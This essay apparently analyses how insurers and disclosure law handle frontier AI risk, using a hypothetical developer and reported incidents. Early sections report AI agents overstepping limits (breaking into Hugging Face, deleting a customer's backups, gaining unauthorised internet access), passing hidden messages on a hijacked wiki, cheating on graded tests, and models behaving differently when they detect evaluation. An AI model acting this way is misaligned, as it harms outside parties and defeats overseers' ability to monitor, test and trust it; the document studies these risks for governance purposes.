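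OpenAI used the research label for another episode, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and passed messages to one another there for about two months, making roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September. Its leadership had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the Commission and said it needs to disclose more about such behaviour.

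A court would probably find that breaking into another company's computers is a security incident, whatever Larkfield calls it. It is less clear whether posting messages on an abandoned wiki is one. An underwriter could avoid the argument by asking whether any model has acted outside the environment its developers set for it, even if it caused no harm. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer (Fortune, 2026). If a developer refused to answer an insurer, the insurer could decline to cover it.

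The English insurer would argue that Larkfield's answer was deliberate or reckless. If the executives believed the research label was accurate, that argument might fail, and the insurer could then void the policy only by proving that it would have refused the risk. The Californian insurer could rescind whatever the executives believed, if the false answer was material.

### A near miss that only one team knew about

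In August a Larkfield AI agent began deleting a customer's backups. An engineer stopped it in time, and the team of five fixed the fault and told nobody.

At OpenAI, one team saw early signs of trouble in late May, including an agent getting internet access it was not supposed to have. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the significance of what had been happening. They let testing resume, and within days the agents broke into Hugging Face. A company in similar circumstances that renewed its insurance in June could have sincerely told its insurer that its senior managers knew of nothing unusual.

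That would not be enough in England, where the company also ought to know what a reasonable search would reveal. In the *Win Win* case, the owner did not have to question a director who knew nothing about the ship's trading, but the engineers who run an AI agent are the obvious people to ask about how it behaves. Larkfield also could not safely dismiss the near miss just because no customer lost data. The scrap dealer Cometsambre lost its policy because it had not disclosed earlier fires, even though none of them had led to a claim.

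The Anthropic incidents raise a more difficult question, because nobody knew about them before July. The evidence was in the company's records, and once the company looked, it found all three incidents in two days. An insurer could argue that a reasonable search would have found them in May. The developer could reply that companies didn't normally search old test transcripts before buying insurance, and the Court of Appeal did consider normal industry practice in *Win Win*. That reply would be weaker for a developer that renewed its policy now without a similar review, because Anthropic has publicly urged other AI companies to carry them out.

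California's Insurance Code requires buyers to disclose what they know, but not to search for more. Under the state's Civil Code, though, a company generally has notice of anything that its agents know and ought, with ordinary care, to tell it. Larkfield's engineers probably ought to have reported the deleted backups, so the company might be unable to claim that it didn't know about them. Transcripts that nobody had read would be much harder to count as knowledge, so in this respect the Californian rule is easier on a company that doesn't search.

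### A stronger model kept inside the company

Since September, Larkfield's staff have been using an unreleased model to write code and run experiments. It is much more capable than anything the company sells. The form's questions covered only released models, so Larkfield did not mention this one.

An unreleased model can still harm outsiders. OpenAI said that an internal-only research model was the main cause of the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web points out that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents begins only when a model goes on the market, so the duty could exclude a model like that. A liability policy might well cover the damage such a model causes, so an underwriter needs to know about the model.

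Larkfield would have two arguments in England. It could say that by asking only about released models, the insurer gave up any right to hear about the others, much as Aviva did in *Clarendon Dental Spa* when it asked only about current partners and directors. That argument is uncertain, because a question about test results for released models doesn't clearly show that the insurer has no interest in what else the developer is running. Larkfield could also say that any insurer of frontier developers should know they have stronger models they haven't released, but Cometsambre's similar argument about scrap metal failed.

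Larkfield has good commercial reasons to keep the details secret, and it may be able to keep most of them so. In England it only has to tell the insurer enough to prompt further questions. Larkfield could write that its staff use a considerably stronger unreleased model with access to the internet, and offer to answer questions in a confidential meeting. It would not have to send the insurer the model's design. If the insurer never followed up, it would have a poor case for voiding the policy later.

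California also requires Larkfield to disclose a material fact that the insurer has no means of finding out, and a secret model's abilities fit that description well. In both places, the insurer would find it hardest to prove what it would have done differently if it had known. It would have strong evidence if it had asked every other developer about unreleased models and charged more to those that had them. If it had never thought about the subject before the claim arrived, Larkfield would probably keep its cover.

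### A forecast

In November, Larkfield's head of research wrote a memo predicting that the company's models would be able to run cyberattacks without human help by the following summer. The company's insurance application does not include this prediction or any other.

The memo expresses a belief, so Larkfield would not have to disclose it in California. In England, the memo could be material if executives read it and bought insurance because of it, since it would then be a concern that led the company to seek cover.

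Calling the memo a forecast would not excuse the company from disclosing the facts behind it. If the head of research had based the forecast on a series of tests in which each new model solved 20 more hacking tasks than the last, the test results would be among those facts.

Larkfield would be in a much worse position if it had written to the insurer that it did not expect any model to reach the threshold next year, while its executives believed the memo. It would be lying about its own opinion, which would breach the English duty of good faith, and the memo would be the insurer's best evidence. California's Insurance Code treats a statement about the future as a promise unless it is clearly only a belief or expectation, so a developer should label any forecast as a forecast.

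### Can a claim about capability be false?

Developers usually want to tell an insurer that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, rather than report only that it solved 94 tasks. If the model later carries one out, the insurer may find it hard to prove that the statement was false when the developer made it.

One reason is that test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. A model that fails a task in ten minutes might solve it in a day, or with better tools. OpenAI found that agents using an exceptionally large amount of reasoning were mainly responsible for the July incident. Quicker, cheaper tests might have shown no sign of the problem.

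Scores can also overstate a model's abilities. In OpenAI's tests, most of the agents involved had obtained the correct answers by cheating, and the company's automatic grader did not check whether they had solved the problems as intended. A high score could therefore reflect skill at finding answers rather than at hacking. That is a different risk, though an insurer might find it equally worrying.

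Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. The best model scored 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that models were less likely to secretly break rules when they believed they were being tested. A developer could therefore report excellent test results in good faith for a model that behaves worse with customers.

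The three Anthropic incidents show how much a model's beliefs about its surroundings can affect what it does. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but persuaded itself otherwise. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. Still, the research model would have looked more dangerous in a simulated test than it was once it recognised a real target. The 2025 findings suggest that tests can also make models look safer than they are.

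The developer has a further defence. When the evidence is this uncertain, "our model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack" is often a statement of belief, which English law requires only to be made in good faith. In *Economides v Commercial Union* (1997), a young man told his home insurer that the contents of his flat were worth £16,000. Burglars then took about £31,000 of property, most of it his parents' valuables. The Court of Appeal held that the insurer had to pay because he only needed to be honest, even if he had no reasonable grounds for his estimate. But the judges recognised that someone who has no idea about a matter cannot honestly claim to believe something about it. A court might expect more of a company full of AI researchers, but an insurer would still have to show that the company did not believe what it wrote.

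This defence has limits, because the developer's opinion rests on facts that an insurer can check. These include the number of tasks the model solved, the time it had, the tools it could use, the number of attempts, whether its safeguards were switched on, whether its recorded reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and any known incidents. Suppose Larkfield told its insurer that its model solved 94 of 200 tasks with one hour each, but left out a second run in which the model solved 130 with ten hours each. The first number would be accurate, but the omission could be a serious breach. The second run would also be good evidence that Larkfield did not believe the model was safely below the threshold.

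An underwriter can make it much harder for a developer to defend a wrong answer as an honest opinion by asking about test results rather than whether a model is dangerous. It could ask for the highest score anyone at the company has recorded on each test, and the conditions under which they recorded it. A wrong answer would then be a false statement of fact, even if the developer sincerely believed its model was safe.

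The English duty to search covers information that is already available, so it does not require a developer to run new tests. The rule against deliberately avoiding the truth also does not apply to a manager who never thought to check. An insurer may want to know what a model can do when given ten hours for each task. If nobody has run that test, questions about past tests will not reveal the result, and the insurer may have to make the test a condition of cover.

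## Can policy terms keep disclosures true after signing?

An insurer that wants to know what a model can do with ten hours per task can require the developer to promise in the policy to run that test. Such promises also address a wider gap in the law. In England, a company owes a duty of fair presentation before the contract begins and at each renewal. It owes the duty again if it asks to change the policy mid-term, but only for changes in the risk relevant to that request. American disclosure rules likewise deal mainly with the application. Otherwise, the insurer generally bears any increase in the risk during the policy year, even if nobody tells it.

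A frontier developer may release several models during a one-year policy. If Larkfield renewed its insurance at the end of September and released four models by late November, even a fully accurate application might not describe any of them.

The general duty of good faith no longer helps the insurer much, because the 2015 Act abolished the right to void a policy for breach of that duty. If Larkfield misled its insurer in May about a new model, the insurer would usually need a policy term that set a consequence for misleading it.

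### Four sailors short

Insurers have traditionally used warranties to keep disclosures true after signing, and the old law enforced them very strictly. In *De Hahn v Hartley* (1786), the policy on a ship called the *Juno* stated that she had sailed from Liverpool with at least 50 hands. She had left with 46 and picked up six more at Anglesey a few hours later. An enemy later captured her with her full crew aboard. The underwriter paid, then learned that she had left Liverpool four hands short and sued to recover the money. Lord Mansfield's court ruled in his favour.

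In 1810, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania restated the rule that a representation only had to be substantially true, but a policyholder had to comply with a warranty literally. It was "perfectly immaterial" why the parties had included the warranty. The 1906 Act kept this rule and ended the insurer's liability from the moment of the breach, even if the policyholder remedied the breach the next day.

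Insurers could also turn every answer on an application form into a warranty by stating that the answers were the "basis of the contract". In *Dawsons v Bonnin* (1922), a Glasgow company gave the wrong address for the garage where it kept its lorry. The mistake was not material to the risk, but the House of Lords held that the insurers did not have to pay when the lorry burned. Under such a clause, Larkfield could have lost its cover by reporting that its model solved 94 hacking tasks when it had solved 93.

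### Suspension instead of termination

Section 9 of the *Insurance Act 2015* stops insurers from turning a business buyer's answers on the proposal form into warranties, and the parties cannot agree otherwise. An insurer can still include warranties, but it has to write each one specifically. False answers on the form fall under the rules on fair presentation, which have graduated remedies.

Section 10 softens the penalty for breaking a warranty. A breach now suspends the insurer's liability until the policyholder remedies it, if the breach can be remedied. The insurer also doesn't have to pay for a later loss attributable to something that happened during the suspension. These rules don't apply in some cases, such as when a later law makes the promise illegal to keep. For example, Parliament might ban companies from sharing the results of biological weapons tests after Larkfield has promised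 to send them to its insurer.

Section 11 of the *Insurance Act 2015* applies to terms that tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. The insurer cannot rely on a breach of such a term if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred, in the circumstances in which it occurred. The Act's official notes give the example of a homeowner who fitted the wrong window locks and then suffered a flood. The insurer should pay for the flood damage.

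This protection has limits. The policyholder has the burden of proof, and it isn't enough to show that the breach did not cause the loss. If burglars came in through the door, the insurer might still argue that poor window locks made a burglary more likely. Section 11 also does not apply to terms that define the risk as a whole, such as a rule that nobody may use an insured car commercially. An AI insurer might try to keep a promise outside section 11 by writing that the policy covers only "models that have passed the agreed tests".

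### Mouldy meat and a grounded yacht

The Court of Appeal first gave guidance on these sections in 2025, in a case about frozen meat. D&S Storage kept the meat for a producer called Scotbeef, and mould contaminated some of it in October 2019. D&S had liability insurance from Lonham. The clause that decided the case, set out in HFW's *Court of Appeal gives key Insurance Act 2015 judgment*, required D&S to declare its trading conditions when the policy began, to keep trading on the conditions Lonham had approved, and to take all reasonable steps to include them in every contract.

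D&S believed that it traded on an industry body's standard terms, which limited its liability and the time for bringing claims, but those terms had never become part of its contract with Scotbeef. The High Court read the three parts of the clause together as a statement made before the insurance contract, so section 9 prevented Lonham from treating any of them as a warranty. The rules on fair presentation applied instead. Because D&S had made an honest mistake and Lonham could not prove that it would have refused the business, the court held that the policy covered the claim.

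The Court of Appeal reversed the decision. It held that only the first part described how things stood at the start, and that the other two were promises about the future. The policy made Lonham's liability conditional on those promises, and D&S had broken both and never remedied the breach, so Lonham owed nothing. D&S had gone into liquidation and Scotbeef was claiming directly from Lonham, so Scotbeef bore the loss.

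The distinction between describing a practice and promising it matters a great deal for AI. "Larkfield tests every model before release" describes a current practice, and if Larkfield is honestly mistaken, the insurer may only be able to reduce a claim. "Larkfield will test every model before release" is a promise, and Larkfield can lose the whole claim by breaking it, even if its executives believed staff were running the tests. In *Court of Appeal landmark decision on the application of the Insurance Act*, the barristers Buckingham and Proctor call this classification fundamental to applying the Act.

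In an American dispute, the promise had much less to do with the loss. In June 2019 a yacht belonging to Raiders Retreat Realty, a Pennsylvania company, ran aground near Fort Lauderdale. Raiders had insured it for up to $550,000, and the Federalist Society puts the damage at $300,000 or more. The insurer, Great Lakes, refused to pay because Raiders had failed to get the yacht's fire-extinguishing equipment inspected or recertified on time. There had been no fire, but Great Lakes maintained that the breach voided the entire policy.

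In *Great Lakes Insurance SE v. Raiders Retreat Realty Co., LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered which state's law applied and did not decide whether the insurer was right about that. The policy specified New York law, while Raiders wanted to bring claims under Pennsylvania law. The justices unanimously held that courts should presume such choices in maritime contracts to be enforceable, with narrow exceptions. The choice can determine whether a breach of warranty defeats a claim. In New York, a breach generally does so only if it materially increased the risk of a loss that the policy covers, but the statute excludes marine insurance. Under section 11 of the English Act, Raiders would have had a strong argument that an overdue fire inspection could not have made the yacht more likely to run aground.

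### Two promises for Larkfield

Suppose that Larkfield's insurer is choosing between two warranties. The first is short:

> Larkfield maintains industry-leading safeguards.

The second is more specific:

> Before Larkfield releases any model, an outside tester will run the 200-task hacking test on it, with ten hours for each task. Larkfield will send the insurer the complete results within two working days after the test ends.

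On 1 March, Larkfield releases a model without running the test. On 10 March, the model breaks into a bank's network while working for a customer, and the bank sues Larkfield for $30 million.

Under the first promise, the insurer would have to prove that Larkfield's safeguards were not "industry-leading" on 10 March. Both sides would hire experts, and Larkfield could probably find some measure on which it beat its competitors. Read literally, the promise could be true of only one company in the industry, and a court would hesitate to hold that every other developer that made the promise had paid for cover that never existed. Courts also tend to interpret real ambiguity against the party that wrote the words, usually the insurer. The insurer would probably pay most of the claim, having learned nothing about the model in the meantime.

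To show that Larkfield broke the second promise, the insurer needs only the release date and the tester's records. It does not have to prove that the test would have revealed the danger. Larkfield would have to show that skipping a hacking test could not have increased the risk of a break-in. That would be very hard, because a bad result might have persuaded Larkfield to delay the release. The table shows how the second promise would probably work in England after different events.

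| What happens after Larkfield skips the test on 1 March | Would the insurer have to pay? |
|---|---|
| The model breaks into the bank on 10 March | Almost certainly not |
| The model defames a politician on 10 March | Probably |
| Larkfield runs the test on 20 March, and the model breaks into a different company in April | Probably, if the results show roughly the risk that the parties expected |
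| The model plants a hidden flaw on 10 March, Larkfield runs the test on 20 March, and thieves use the flaw in April | Probably not, because the loss began during the breach |

Larkfield can remedy its breach even though it missed the deadline. CMS give the example of a policyholder that promises to install a burglar alarm by a certain date and does so late. The breach may count as remedied once the alarm reduces the risk of theft to the level the parties originally had in mind. Unlike an alarm, however, a test only measures the risk. If the late test showed that the model could solve 180 tasks, the insurer could argue that the risk was still very different from the one it had agreed to cover.

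The defamation claim is less secure in the United States. It might survive in New York, where the breach has to be relevant to the kind of loss. California's Insurance Code allows rescission for the breach of a material warranty, and a policy can expressly extend this to immaterial warranties. Even in England, the parties can agree to stricter consequences than those in sections 10 and 11.

The second promise still has a drafting problem because it combines running a test with sending an email. If Larkfield ran the test on time but sent the results a week late, it would want to argue that a late email could not have increased the risk of a break-in. But in *MOK Petro v Argo* (2024), a High Court judge suggested, without having to decide the point, that section 11 concerns the effect of complying with the whole term, not the effect of the particular breach. Larkfield would be safer if the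 testing and the reporting were separate promises.

A more serious limitation is that bad results have no consequences under the promise. Larkfield would keep its word even if it found that its model solved 180 of the 200 tasks, sent the insurer the results the next day and released the model anyway. To respond before renewal, the insurer needs another term that lets it charge more, exclude that model or cancel the policy.

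### Changes and incidents

A notice-of-change clause can help keep disclosures true by requiring the policyholder to tell the insurer when the risk changes. It also specifies what the insurer may do in response. General wording is a poor choice because courts can interpret it narrowly. In *Kausar v Eagle Star* (1996), a property policy required the owner to report any change of circumstances that increased the risk. The Court of Appeal held that this applied only to changes so large that the insurer had never agreed to cover the new situation. A frontier developer could argue that its insurer expects it to build more powerful models, so it need not report another one. The clause should therefore list specific events, such as each new model that staff or customers can use, each model that reaches a danger threshold, and each decision to switch off a safeguard.

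An incident-reporting condition might require Larkfield to tell the insurer within 72 hours whenever a model acts outside the environment its developers set. The pressure to comply depends on the kind of condition. Pinsent Masons explain that if the policyholder breaches a "condition precedent" to liability, the insurer can refuse the claim, although the rest of the policy continues. If the policyholder breaches an ordinary condition, the insurer can only claim damages for what the breach cost it, which is rarely much. Calling every term a condition precedent does not necessarily make it one. Many American states also require an insurer to show that late notice of a claim harmed it before it can refuse to pay.

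The clause also needs to specify whose knowledge starts the 72 hours. At OpenAI, one team saw warning signs in May that leaders failed to understand in July. If the 72 hours start only when an executive learns of an incident, a company has little reason to make sure that staff report incidents to executives. But if they start when any employee notices something odd, Larkfield might break the condition every week.

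Even a well-drafted condition may do little to get near misses reported. If Larkfield hides one and no claim results, the insurer has no claim to refuse, and the concealment may have no consequences for Larkfield until the next renewal. An insurer that wants earlier reports could make prompt reporting a warranty, so that failing to report suspends cover for related losses, or it could offer a lower premium in return for reports.

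### Checking instead of trusting

All these terms work only if someone finds out when the developer breaks them. Because a questionnaire describes a developer only once a year, Trout and colleagues want insurers to check AI systems continuously. They recommend standard benchmarks, tests under realistic working conditions, deliberate attempts to break the system, and "chaos testing", which means introducing a fault to see whether it spreads. Testers would repeat at least some of these about every three months, and auditors would review all the company's controls once a year. A company would have time to fix any problems an audit found, and if it didn't, it could pay more or lose its cover at renewal.

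Certification connects these checks to the policy. Cyber insurers already use the security standard ISO 27001 for this, and a company that lets its certificate lapse, or wrongly states that it has one, may face a dispute over its cover. A certificate is easier to verify than a claim of "industry-leading safeguards" because the insurer can look up whether it was valid on a given day.

AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, is the main certification that aims to do this for AI agents. It has more than 50 controls, an annual audit and quarterly technical retests. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, companies must record which changes to their AI systems need formal approval and who approved them. In a dispute over an untested release, that record could show whether Larkfield's managers had knowingly skipped the test.

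Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification decides which system to submit. The company also chooses its own auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results too. An insurer should do the same, and check that the certificate covers the model customers are using.

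The biggest concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says AIUC also helps companies fix their weaknesses before it tests them. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated, and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That is a real incentive, but its strength depends on how much of the losses AIUC would bear itself rather than pass on to other insurers.

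Many of the people who recommend these checks also sell them. Trout and colleagues' report discloses that three of its authors, including the lead author, work for AIUC. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, makes a similar case for audits and standards, and two of the three co-founded AIUC. Schellman and BSI sell audits for AIUC-1. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that one of Anthropic's founders invested in AIUC, so a certifier of AI products has an investor from a company that makes them.

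Evidence that closer checking reduces losses comes mostly from cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues report that the best-performing quarter of large American cyber insurers spent an average of 29% of their premiums on claims and related defence costs, a much lower share than in the market as a whole. They attribute this partly to stricter selection and help with security. But they sorted the insurers by this same percentage, so the best quarter would have a low figure even if some of its members had been lucky. They acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers make their customers more secure.

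AIUC-1 is also a poor fit for a frontier developer. It covers agents that businesses deploy, and Trout and colleagues note that it has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. Larkfield could get a certificate for the coding agent it sells while the stronger model its staff use remained outside the audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* fit better. Under these guidelines, auditors should confirm that a model provider has an independent assessment at least once a year and that the assessment includes material changes such as new model architectures. But if Larkfield released a new model every few weeks, it could release many before the next annual audit.

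Trout and colleagues hope that checking will eventually become automatic. Model providers would send insurers data about their business customers, such as which model each one uses, whether it has switched off content filters, and how often its agents take high-impact actions. An insurer could then notice a change within days. This could work well for a bank that runs an agent on Larkfield's model, because the data would come from Larkfield and not from the bank, which is the policyholder. But if Larkfield is the policyholder, the insurer would be relying on Larkfield's own data to check it.

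An insurer could reduce this dependence by having an outside tester run the agreed tests on the developer's systems and report directly to the insurer. The policy could also require Larkfield to keep complete logs of what its agents do and to store copies with a third party, so that the logs would be hard for Larkfield to alter. After an incident, the insurer could compare the logs with what Larkfield had promised and reported during the year.

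## When does the threat of losing cover make honesty pay?

An insurer can save a lot of money by leaving most of its checking until a developer makes a claim. Suppose a thorough review of a developer's logs, test results and emails costs $5 million, and each developer has a 2% chance of a very large loss in any year. Reviewing 50 developers before they bought cover would cost $250 million. Reviewing only those that suffered a loss would cost about $5 million, because on average one of the 50 would. The cheaper method works only if the prospect of a review keeps developers honest when they apply.

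### Why late checks can work

In 1976 the economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz studied a market in which buyers know their own risk and insurers cannot check it. Insurers can still sort the buyers by offering a cheap policy with a large deductible, which is the part of a loss that the buyer bears. Risky buyers avoid that policy because they expect to pay the deductible more often. Safe buyers end up with less cover than they want because they have no other way to show that they are safe. The market may have no stable set of policies, for example when few buyers are risky.

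Dixit (1999), in *Adverse Selection and Insurance with Uberrima Fides*, added the duty of utmost good faith to this model. The insurer asks buyers about their risk, investigates some claims, and voids the policy of anyone who lied. Lando (2016), in *Optimal Rules of Negligent Misrepresentation in Insurance Contract Law*, explains that the duty makes a stable market more likely and, where one already exists, leaves some buyers better off and nobody worse off. The gains go to safe buyers, who can get more cover because risky buyers no longer gain by imitating them. The insurer need not investigate people who admitted to being high risks, since nobody gains by pretending to be riskier than they are.

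### What a lie would cost Larkfield

Larkfield, the imaginary developer, now wants $400 million of liability cover for a year. The figures in this example are hypothetical and don't come from the economists' papers. Larkfield has a 2% chance of a loss that uses up all $400 million and no chance of a smaller one, so its expected loss is $8 million. The proper premium is $10 million, which leaves the insurer $2 million for costs and profit. If Larkfield gave a false answer about a near miss, it could look safer and pay only $6 million.

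The lie saves Larkfield $4 million straight away and costs it nothing unless there is a loss. Let q be the chance that, after a loss, the insurer discovers the falsehood and succeeds in acting on it. If it voids the whole policy and keeps the premium, then:

**Expected cost of the lie = 2% × q × $400 million = q × $8 million**

Honesty pays only if the average cost of lying exceeds $4 million, so q must be above 50%. If q is 30%, the lie costs $2.4 million on average and leaves Larkfield $1.6 million better off. If q is 70%, the lie costs $5.6 million and leaves it $1.6 million worse off. An insurer that rescinds a policy often has to return the premium, but a $6 million refund raises the threshold for q only to about 51%. Many disputes would end in a settlement, in which case q can stand for the share of the claim Larkfield expects to give up.

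The penalty is the same size however much the lie saved, so small lies are easier to deter than big ones.

| How much the lie cuts the premium | Saving | Value of q at which honesty starts to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | 12.5% |
| 40% | $4 million | 50% |
| 60% | $6 million | 75% |
| 80% | $8 million | 100% |

This result is awkward for AI safety because the most alarming facts are likely to raise the premium most. A developer might disclose a slightly worrying test score and still hide a serious incident.

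### Why a smaller payment deters so little

Under proportionate reduction, the insurer would pay Larkfield 60% of its claim, because Larkfield paid 60% of the proper premium. Larkfield would lose $160 million instead of $400 million. The expected cost of the lie would fall to 2% × q × $160 million, or q × $3.2 million. Even if the insurer were certain to succeed, the expected cost would be $3.2 million, which is less than the $4 million saving.

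Changing the size of the lie would not help. Call the proper premium P, the expected loss L, and the fraction of the premium that the lie saves s. The lie saves s × P. Proportionate reduction cuts the claim by the same fraction, so the lie costs q × s × L on average. Honesty pays only if:

**q × s × L > s × P, which simplifies to q × L > P**

The size of the lie cancels out. Insurers normally charge more than the expected loss to cover their expenses, so P is larger than L, and q would have to exceed 100% for honesty to pay. If proportionate reduction is the worst that can happen, a risk-neutral buyer, meaning one that cares only about its average outcome, therefore always gains by lying.

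Lando gets a similar result from a life insurance case. In *Henwood v. Prudential* (1967), a woman who had seen a psychiatrist as a teenager denied having had any "nervous or mental disorder". She later died in a car accident, and the court held her policy void even though the false answer had nothing to do with her death. Lando supposes that her true chance of dying was 6%, that she paid $4 instead of $6 for $100 of cover, and that the insurer checks every claim. Proportionate reduction would cut her cover to about $67, making her expected payout $4, the same as she paid. The lie gains her nothing on average and leaves her with less cover than she wanted, so a cautious person would tell the truth. But Lando's premiums exclude the insurer's expenses. When premiums include them, the buyer has something to gain from lying even if the insurer catches every lie.

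In a 2013 draft, the American Law Institute considered a still gentler remedy, in which the insurer would deduct only the unpaid premium from the claim. Larkfield would then lose $4 million from a $400 million payment. With a 2% chance of a claim, the expected penalty is at most $80,000.

English law applies proportionate reduction only to breaches not proved deliberate or reckless, so if the insurer proves that Larkfield lied on purpose, the 50% threshold applies again. But an insurer may prove that an answer was false without proving what the executives were thinking. If it has a 70% chance of proving the falsehood, the average penalty is smaller than the saving unless it also has at least a 52% chance of then proving that the breach was deliberate or reckless.

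Carelessness is a worse problem. A developer that doesn't search its records properly may get a cheaper policy without knowingly lying. If the insurer later finds the omission, it can usually only reduce the claim payment. On these figures, the developer is still better off, and it has also saved the cost of the search.

### Less to lose, or more to gain

The 50% threshold assumes Larkfield could pay the $400 million itself. Suppose it has only $100 million. If its insurer voids the policy after a total loss, Larkfield goes bankrupt, and the injured people never receive the other $300 million. The lie's expected cost to Larkfield is 2% × q × $100 million, or q × $2 million, so honesty never pays. Proportionate reduction would also bankrupt Larkfield, because it could not cover the missing $160 million. A company that cannot pay the damages it may owe is called judgment-proof, and it has no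 financial reason to care about losses beyond its assets. The threat can work in this example only if Larkfield has more than $200 million to lose, and if q is 70% it needs about $286 million.

A company with $100 million would also have little reason to buy this policy voluntarily. Its expected loss without insurance is only $2 million, so it would probably pay $10 million for cover only if a customer, an investor or the law required it. That makes lying more tempting, because the company mainly needs the certificate of insurance and cares less whether the insurer would ever pay.

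The second complication is that a lie can gain a developer much more than a lower premium. Suppose an honest answer would lead the insurer to require another month of tests, and the delay would cost Larkfield $20 million in profits. The lie would then be worth $24 million, three times the most that losing cover could cost Larkfield on average. Even if the insurer were certain to discover the lie, the policy limit would have to exceed $1.2 billion for honesty to pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) describes frontier AI companies as racing for market share, with their survival possibly at stake. If that is right, an earlier release could easily be worth far more than any change in the premium.

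Developers may have other reasons to be honest. A court case over a false application could embarrass the company, make other insurers wary of it and expose its executives to lawsuits. People may also dislike lying, which Lando leaves out of the model but expects would allow the law to be more lenient. Avoiding these deterrents could easily be worth more than $4 million, and they may matter more to a well-known developer than losing cover.

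Risk aversion also strengthens deterrence. A $400 million loss could be far more than 100 times as bad as a $4 million one, particularly if it threatened the company's survival. One common formula for risk aversion treats every doubling of wealth as equally valuable. If Larkfield has $600 million and follows that formula, honesty becomes the better choice when q is about 30%, rather than 50%. Proportionate reduction still narrowly fails to deter the lie, but a more risk-averse buyer would tell the truth under either remedy.

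It is unclear how much weight this deserves. Trout treats firms as typically risk-neutral, and explains that large ones often buy insurance partly because insurers are good at handling claims and preventing losses. A start-up whose founders have most of their money in it is likely to be more cautious. But Trout expects many founders in a young industry to be overconfident, and a founder who thinks a disaster is nearly impossible won't worry much about being uninsured against one.

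### Would the insurer bother to check?

Dixit assumed that insurers could commit in advance to checking a certain share of claims. *Costly risk verification without commitment in competitive insurance markets* (Picard, 2009) dropped that assumption. If every buyer were honest, an insurer would stop investigating claims because it would be wasting its money, and buyers would then realise that they could lie safely. In Lando's account of the solution to this problem, neither side is sure what the other will do. Some buyers lie, which makes checking worthwhile, and insurers check often enough to discourage others from lying.

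An insurer needs only a little suspicion to justify reviewing a claim as large as Larkfield's. If a $5 million review could save the insurer $400 million, it is worth doing whenever the chance of success is above 1.25%. If the review could only reduce the claim by $160 million, the chance would have to be just over 3%. The insurer would almost certainly investigate, so the main uncertainty in q is whether it would find the falsehood and win the dispute.

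For a smaller claim of $10 million, the same review is worthwhile only if it has at least a 50% chance of voiding the policy, ignoring any other claims the policy might cover. With proportionate reduction, the review would save at most $4 million, which is less than it costs. Lando points out that insurers may not check at all without a strict rule.

Large losses are also rare, so these thorough checks would be too. An insurer covering five developers like Larkfield would expect one total loss every ten years, with a 36% chance of none in any ten-year period. The calculation of q × $8 million already allows for the small chance of a loss in a single year, so rarity alone doesn't change the 50% threshold, but it makes q very hard to estimate. An executive who saw several competitors lose their cover would take the threat seriously. The lie could save $4 million at every renewal, though, and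 an executive who had never heard of a developer losing cover might treat q as zero, and would probably have changed jobs before the first investigation.

Investigating claims can't reveal a hidden danger before it leads to a claim, so it matters whether the insurer also checks before issuing the policy. Strauss (2008), in *Uberrimae Fidei and Adverse Selection*, a short paper by a doctoral student, argues that strict courts can remove the insurer's reason to check. If some buyers don't understand their own risk or the duty to disclose, an insurer can collect their premiums, void the policies of those that suffer losses, and keep the money from the others. Strauss shows that such an insurer would prefer not to check in advance even if checking were free. It has a reason to check only if a court might make it pay those buyers' claims.

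The Larkfield example shows that an insurer that can void the policy can expect to earn more from a liar than from an honest developer. The insurer expects to make $2 million from an honest Larkfield, before expenses. If Larkfield lies and q is 70%, the insurer collects $6 million and expects to pay $2.4 million, which leaves $3.6 million. Leaving aside the cost of investigations, the insurer starts to earn more from a dishonest Larkfield at exactly the point where lying stops being profitable for Larkfield, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Under proportionate reduction, the insurer would make only $240,000 from the liar at the same value of q. Proportionate reduction therefore deters lying less, but it gives insurers more reason to find out the truth before they sell the policy.

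Insurers seem to differ in when they check applicants' answers. *Postclaim Underwriting and the Verification of Insured Information* (Bisco, McCullough and Nyce, 2019) models this choice and examines claims that life insurers had denied or resisted. In the model, some insurers may verify answers mainly after claims while others do not, depending on their costs, and the data supported this. AI insurers could divide the same way. An insurer that already employs people who can test models might find early checks cheap, while a general insurer would have to hire testers for each application.

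### Honest mistakes

A developer can tell its insurer what it believes about a model and still be wrong. Dixit and Picard (2002), in *On the Role of Good Faith in Insurance Contracting*, allowed for this by assuming that buyers receive only an imperfect signal of their own risk. According to Lando, they found that voiding the policy is the best rule if the signal is reliable enough. If it isn't, the rule also punishes people who reported the signal honestly. Suppose that one in ten honest developers with a total loss had made a material mistake on its application, and that the insurer could void the policy in 70% of those cases. Then 7% of honest developers with a total loss would lose their cover.

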